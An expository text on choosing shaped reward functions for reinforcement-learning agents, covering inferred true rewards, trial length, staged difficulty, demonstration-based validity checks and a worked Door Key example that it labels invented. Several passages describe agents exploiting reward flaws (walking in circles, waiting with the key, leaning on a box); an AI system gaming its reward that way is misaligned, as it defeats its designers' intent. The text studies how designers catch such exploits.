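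Let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the designer wrote, $r^*$ a possible true reward and E the training environment. If $U_E(r^*, \tilde r)$ is the amount of true reward collected in E by an agent that optimises $\tilde r$, one way to write the assumption is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, E) \propto e^{\beta\, U_E(r^*, \tilde r)}$$

where β says how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

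$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, E) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*, E)\,P(r^*)$$

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a room with a plain floor and no lava. The reward gives 1 for the goal and −0.01 per step, and has no term for lava. The agent behaves the same way in this room whatever the designer thinks of lava, so the choice of reward is no evidence about lava's true value and leaves the probabilities for that value unchanged.

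Suppose a room contains lava, and the reward as written makes a 10-step route across one lava square worth 0.90 and a 16-step route around it worth 0.84. An agent that takes the reward literally walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the inferred probabilities to plan cautiously. If −1 is among the plausible values for lava, the short route could be worth as little as −0.10, so a cautious agent takes the longer one.

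The lesson for someone choosing between shaped rewards is that a win on the easier version is evidence only about the features in that version. But the method doesn't rank the candidates for the target. It treats the true objective as unknown, while here the designer already has a task metric and doesn't know how training with each reward will turn out. Caution could also backfire on a hard target, where the agent may have to deal with unfamiliar things to succeed.

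*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the method combines them by treating each as an observation about the same true reward. The paper reports that this took designers less work and performed better overall than designing one reward for all the environments together. This somewhat supports using several easier versions, although the method infers a new reward instead of choosing among existing ones.

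### How long a trial should be

A short trial is also a simplification, even if the task stays the same. It favours rewards that help an agent learn something quickly, and it can end before the agent discovers how to exploit a flaw in the reward. Wang and colleagues tried three lengths for the trials that their language model used to revise its rewards. The table gives the success rates after full training, averaged over three runs for each setting.

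| Task | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

On DoorKey, two of the three runs with 300-episode trials succeeded and the third ended at 0%. On KeyCorridor, only the longest trials worked reliably. But three runs are very few, and other sets of runs in the paper with the standard 500-episode trials averaged anywhere from 35% to 87% on KeyCorridor, so luck may explain much of the apparent jump from 40% to 100%. The trials also guided revisions to a reward, so comparing fixed rewards might require trials of a different length.

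If the final training takes 3,000 episodes, three trials of 500 episodes add 50% to it, and three of 800 add 80%. Training all three candidates in full would take 9,000 episodes. A sensible compromise is to start with short trials and lengthen them if the candidates' results are too close to tell apart. Similarly, Metoyer found no clear difference between the two baselines at a million steps and gave the search two million steps.

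Another useful check is to train an agent with the leading candidate reward on the easier version for much longer than the original trial, which takes only a run or two. If the agent's success rate climbs and then falls while its shaped return keeps rising, it has probably found a flaw in the reward that didn't show up in the short trial.

Sometimes it is better to use episodes for more training than for choosing a reward. On Hopper, the five methods that Wang and colleagues compared had average returns between 453 and 549 after about a thousand episodes of final training. Training for 1,600 episodes with no shaping gave an average return of 882.

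### Raising the difficulty in stages

The designer can test candidates on intermediate levels to avoid one large jump from the easiest version to the target. All candidates start on an easy level, and the better ones move on to a harder level, where the designer ranks them again. With 48 training runs, for example, the designer could test 16 candidates once each on the first level, eight of them twice each on the second, and four of them four times each on the third.

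All candidates that tie at the top should advance to the next level. If the target were the 16×16 Door Key grid, the 8×8 grid could serve as an intermediate level, and it would separate the three rewards that tied on the 5×5 grid in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Rewards that might help only when exploration is hard should also advance, even if they rank low at first. The trend across levels also helps predict performance on the target. A reward that falls from 90% to 30% success between two levels is less promising than one that falls from 80% to 65%.

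An experiment by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, comes close to testing this. They searched for language-model agents that are good at writing rewards. Each agent wrote a reward for a simulated four-legged robot, a new policy learned to walk with it, and the search scored the agent by how well the robot walked. In one group of five searches, the walking task stayed the same throughout. In the other group, it got harder in stages:

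- From the first evaluation, the robot walked on open ground.
- From the 20th, some tests put a corner in its path, made of two slabs that were each half a metre wide.
- From the 50th, some tests used slabs one metre wide, which are hard to get around once the robot is caught between them.

The easier tests stayed in use at every stage, so an agent couldn't win by handling only the obstacles. After 125 evaluations, the best agent from each search wrote six new rewards for jumping as high as possible, a task the search had never used. The score was the robot's greatest torso height in metres, and anything above 0.3494 counted as a jump.

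| | Same task throughout | Harder in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean height | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Standard deviation over 30 trials | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| Searches that produced a jump | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Policy trainings per search | 325 | 291 |
| Language-model tokens per search, weighted by price | 48.3 million | 53.8 million |

The staged searches did better using about the same resources, but the evidence is weak because each group had only five searches. If the two methods were equally good and eight of the ten searches produced a jump, all five staged searches would be among those eight about 22% of the time. The result also concerns agents that write rewards, rather than a fixed set of rewards carried through the stages. Jumping is also a different task from walking, not a harder version of it.

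### Checks on the target without a success

Some checks on the target task don't need an agent that succeeds at it. If the designer can write a small model of the target, value iteration can show whether the best behaviour under each reward is the intended one, as it did in Hungry-Thirsty. The model can leave out most details, but it should keep the target's distances, episode length and discount factor, because these often determine whether a reward is valid.

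When even a small model is too much work, a designer with one recorded success can calculate the return each reward would have given it and compare that with the return for recorded failures. The success can come from a human operator or a hand-written program. The failures take no extra work to collect, because every agent that scored zero in a trial on the target has already produced some.

For a given candidate, let $G_{\text{success}}$ be its return for the demonstration and $G_{\text{fail}}$ its return for the behaviour of the failed agent that trained on it. If $G_{\text{fail}} > G_{\text{success}}$, the agent earned more by failing than it would have earned by copying the demonstration, so the reward is probably invalid. If $G_{\text{success}}$ is higher, the reward favours the right behaviour over this failure, and the agent simply didn't find it. More practice may help in that case.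 (The demonstration should be a good one, since a slow, clumsy success can earn less than a failure even if a quick success would earn more.)

The reward that gives 0.02 per forward step fails this test on the 8×8 Door Key grid, because walking in circles earns more than finishing. Metoyer's reward passes it even with the free reset, because reaching the goal still earned the most there. The test can rule out an invalid reward, but passing it doesn't show that a reward is easy to learn from.

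*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks recorded episodes or sets of episodes from best to worst, the reward's returns give a second ranking, and the coefficient is the tau-b between the two. The person's ranking can be partial.

Suppose a person ranks four Door Key episodes from best to worst: reaching the goal, opening the door without reaching the goal, picking up the key, and walking in circles. A reward function that puts circling first and keeps the rest in order gets three of the six pairs right and a coefficient of 0. One that swaps only the two best episodes, or only the two worst, gets five pairs right and a coefficient of 0.67. But swapping the two best gives more reward for stopping at the open door than for reaching the goal, while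 swapping the two worst may do no harm. A designer should therefore look separately at the pairs that contain a success.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a user study in which participants guided by the coefficient ended up with rewards whose agents succeeded more often. They also rated the work as 30% less demanding, though it still took them around 40 iterations. Calculating the coefficient takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into ranking the episodes, which a person has to do.

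Another warning sign is a high shaped return with a low success rate. Wang and colleagues checked for this automatically. When the average shaped return was above 0.5 and success was below 20%, the language model received a warning that its reward might be letting the agent collect bonuses without finishing the task.

The alarm produced false positives. Simulated running and hopping have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero while returns were around 2,000. The alarm went off every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On KeyCorridor, turning the alarm off raised success from 71% to 100%, in three runs each. But in a separate test there, raising the return needed to trigger the alarm from 0.3 to 1.0, which should have reduced false alarms, lowered success from 74% to 48%, with at most five runs per setting. The KeyCorridor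 results are too noisy to show how much harm the alarm did.

If every candidate fails on the target, the alarm's success condition is always met, so the alarm depends only on whether the return exceeds 0.5. A good reward can set it off simply because its agent has picked up the key and opened the door. A fairer measure divides each failed agent's return by the return for a demonstrated success under the same reward. A ratio of 0.6 may just reflect partial progress, but a ratio above 1 means that the reward gives a higher return for failing than for the demonstrated success.

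A high success rate on the easier version can also hide problems, so it helps to watch the agents. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model to interpret video of each trained agent and suggest changes to the reward. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a box with its hands. Early in the search, the agent succeeded every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instructions, because it leaned on the box with its torso. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68. A language model also did this scoring. A trick like leaning might well fail with a heavier box or on rougher ground, and a designer who looked only at success rates would have missed it.

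### Starting from a partly competent agent

The checks so far can reject rewards, but they don't measure which of the remaining rewards works best on the target task. To measure that, the designer needs agents that sometimes succeed at the target task. The designer can get such agents by training them on an easier version first, as in the pen-spinning demonstration by Ma and colleagues, or by mixing easier problems into their training.

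A reward chosen on an easier version of a task can also work on the target, as pen spinning shows. The agent that had practised turning the pen couldn't complete a single spin until it trained further on spinning with the same reward. Ma and colleagues didn't compare this reward with the others on the spinning task, so the result doesn't show that it was the best choice.

To make that comparison, a designer would copy one partly competent agent for each candidate reward and continue training each copy on the target with its reward. If the candidates started from different agents, a better starting agent could be mistaken for a better reward. The starting agent also shouldn't have been trained with any of the candidate rewards, since that would give that candidate an advantage. It could learn from a reward outside the comparison or by imitating demonstrations.

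If candidate rewards are tested by training from a half-trained agent, the final training should start from that same agent, because a reward that improves a half-trained agent may be useless for training one from scratch. A warm start also doesn't always help much. Lee and colleagues added one to a Eureka-style search by starting each round from the previous round's best agent, and average success on two tasks rose only from 50% to 55%, with three runs per task.

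### A worked selection

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. The target is a 16×16 Door Key grid with a strip of lava, a limit of 2,560 steps and a discount factor of 0.999. The designer has eight candidates, each of which adds something to the task reward:

- A: a potential that rises when the agent has the key and again when the door is open
- B: one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door
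- C: the bonuses from B plus 0.002 for each step forward
- D: a small charge at every step for the straight-line distance to the goal
- E: a potential based on the walking distance to the goal by way of the key and the door
- F: a small bonus for each new view
- G: the bonuses from B and a penalty for touching lava
- H: 0.01 for every step with the key in hand

Each of the eight candidates scores zero in a single trial on the target. The designer then plays the game by hand, reaches the goal in 40 steps, and calculates what each reward gives for this episode and for some failures. With C, wandering until time runs out earns about 1.85, while finishing earns about 1.03. With H, picking up the key and then waiting earns about 9, while finishing earns 1.2. The designer rejects both rewards based on this check, which requires no training.

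The designer makes two easier versions that keep the lava. One is a 6×6 grid, and the other is a 12×12 grid on which the agent starts at the locked door with the key. Over five runs on each version, agents trained on only the task reward succeed 35% of the time on the first and 20% on the second, which leaves room for the candidates to do better. The designer trains three agents per remaining candidate on each version.

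| Candidate | 6×6 grid | Start at the door | Full task, 10×10 grid | Target, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 71% | 31% | 6% |
| B | 97% | 55% | | |
| D | 90% | 12% | | |
| E | 93% | 78% | 52% | 11% |
| F | 60% | 40% | | |
| G | 88% | 70% | 50% | 24% |

B would have won on the 6×6 grid alone. E, A and G rank highest by their worst score on the two versions, so the designer tests them on the full task on a 10×10 grid. The designer also tests F, in case its bonus for new views needs a larger grid to help. With five agents each, F scores only 4%, so the designer drops it. The scores of E and G are too close to show which is better.

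For the last comparison, the designer records thirty successful games on the target and trains an agent to imitate them. This agent reaches the goal in 2% of attempts. Copies of it then continue training on the target, five with A, five with E and five with G. The copies with G succeed in 18–30% of attempts and those with E in 6–15%. Five more copies with G, trained with new random seeds, average 21%.

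The whole selection takes 95 training runs: 8 trials on the target, 10 runs for the baselines, 36 on the two easier versions, 20 on the 10×10 grid, 1 for the imitating agent, and then 20 more on the target. The designer chooses G and starts the final, much longer training from the agent that learned by imitation.
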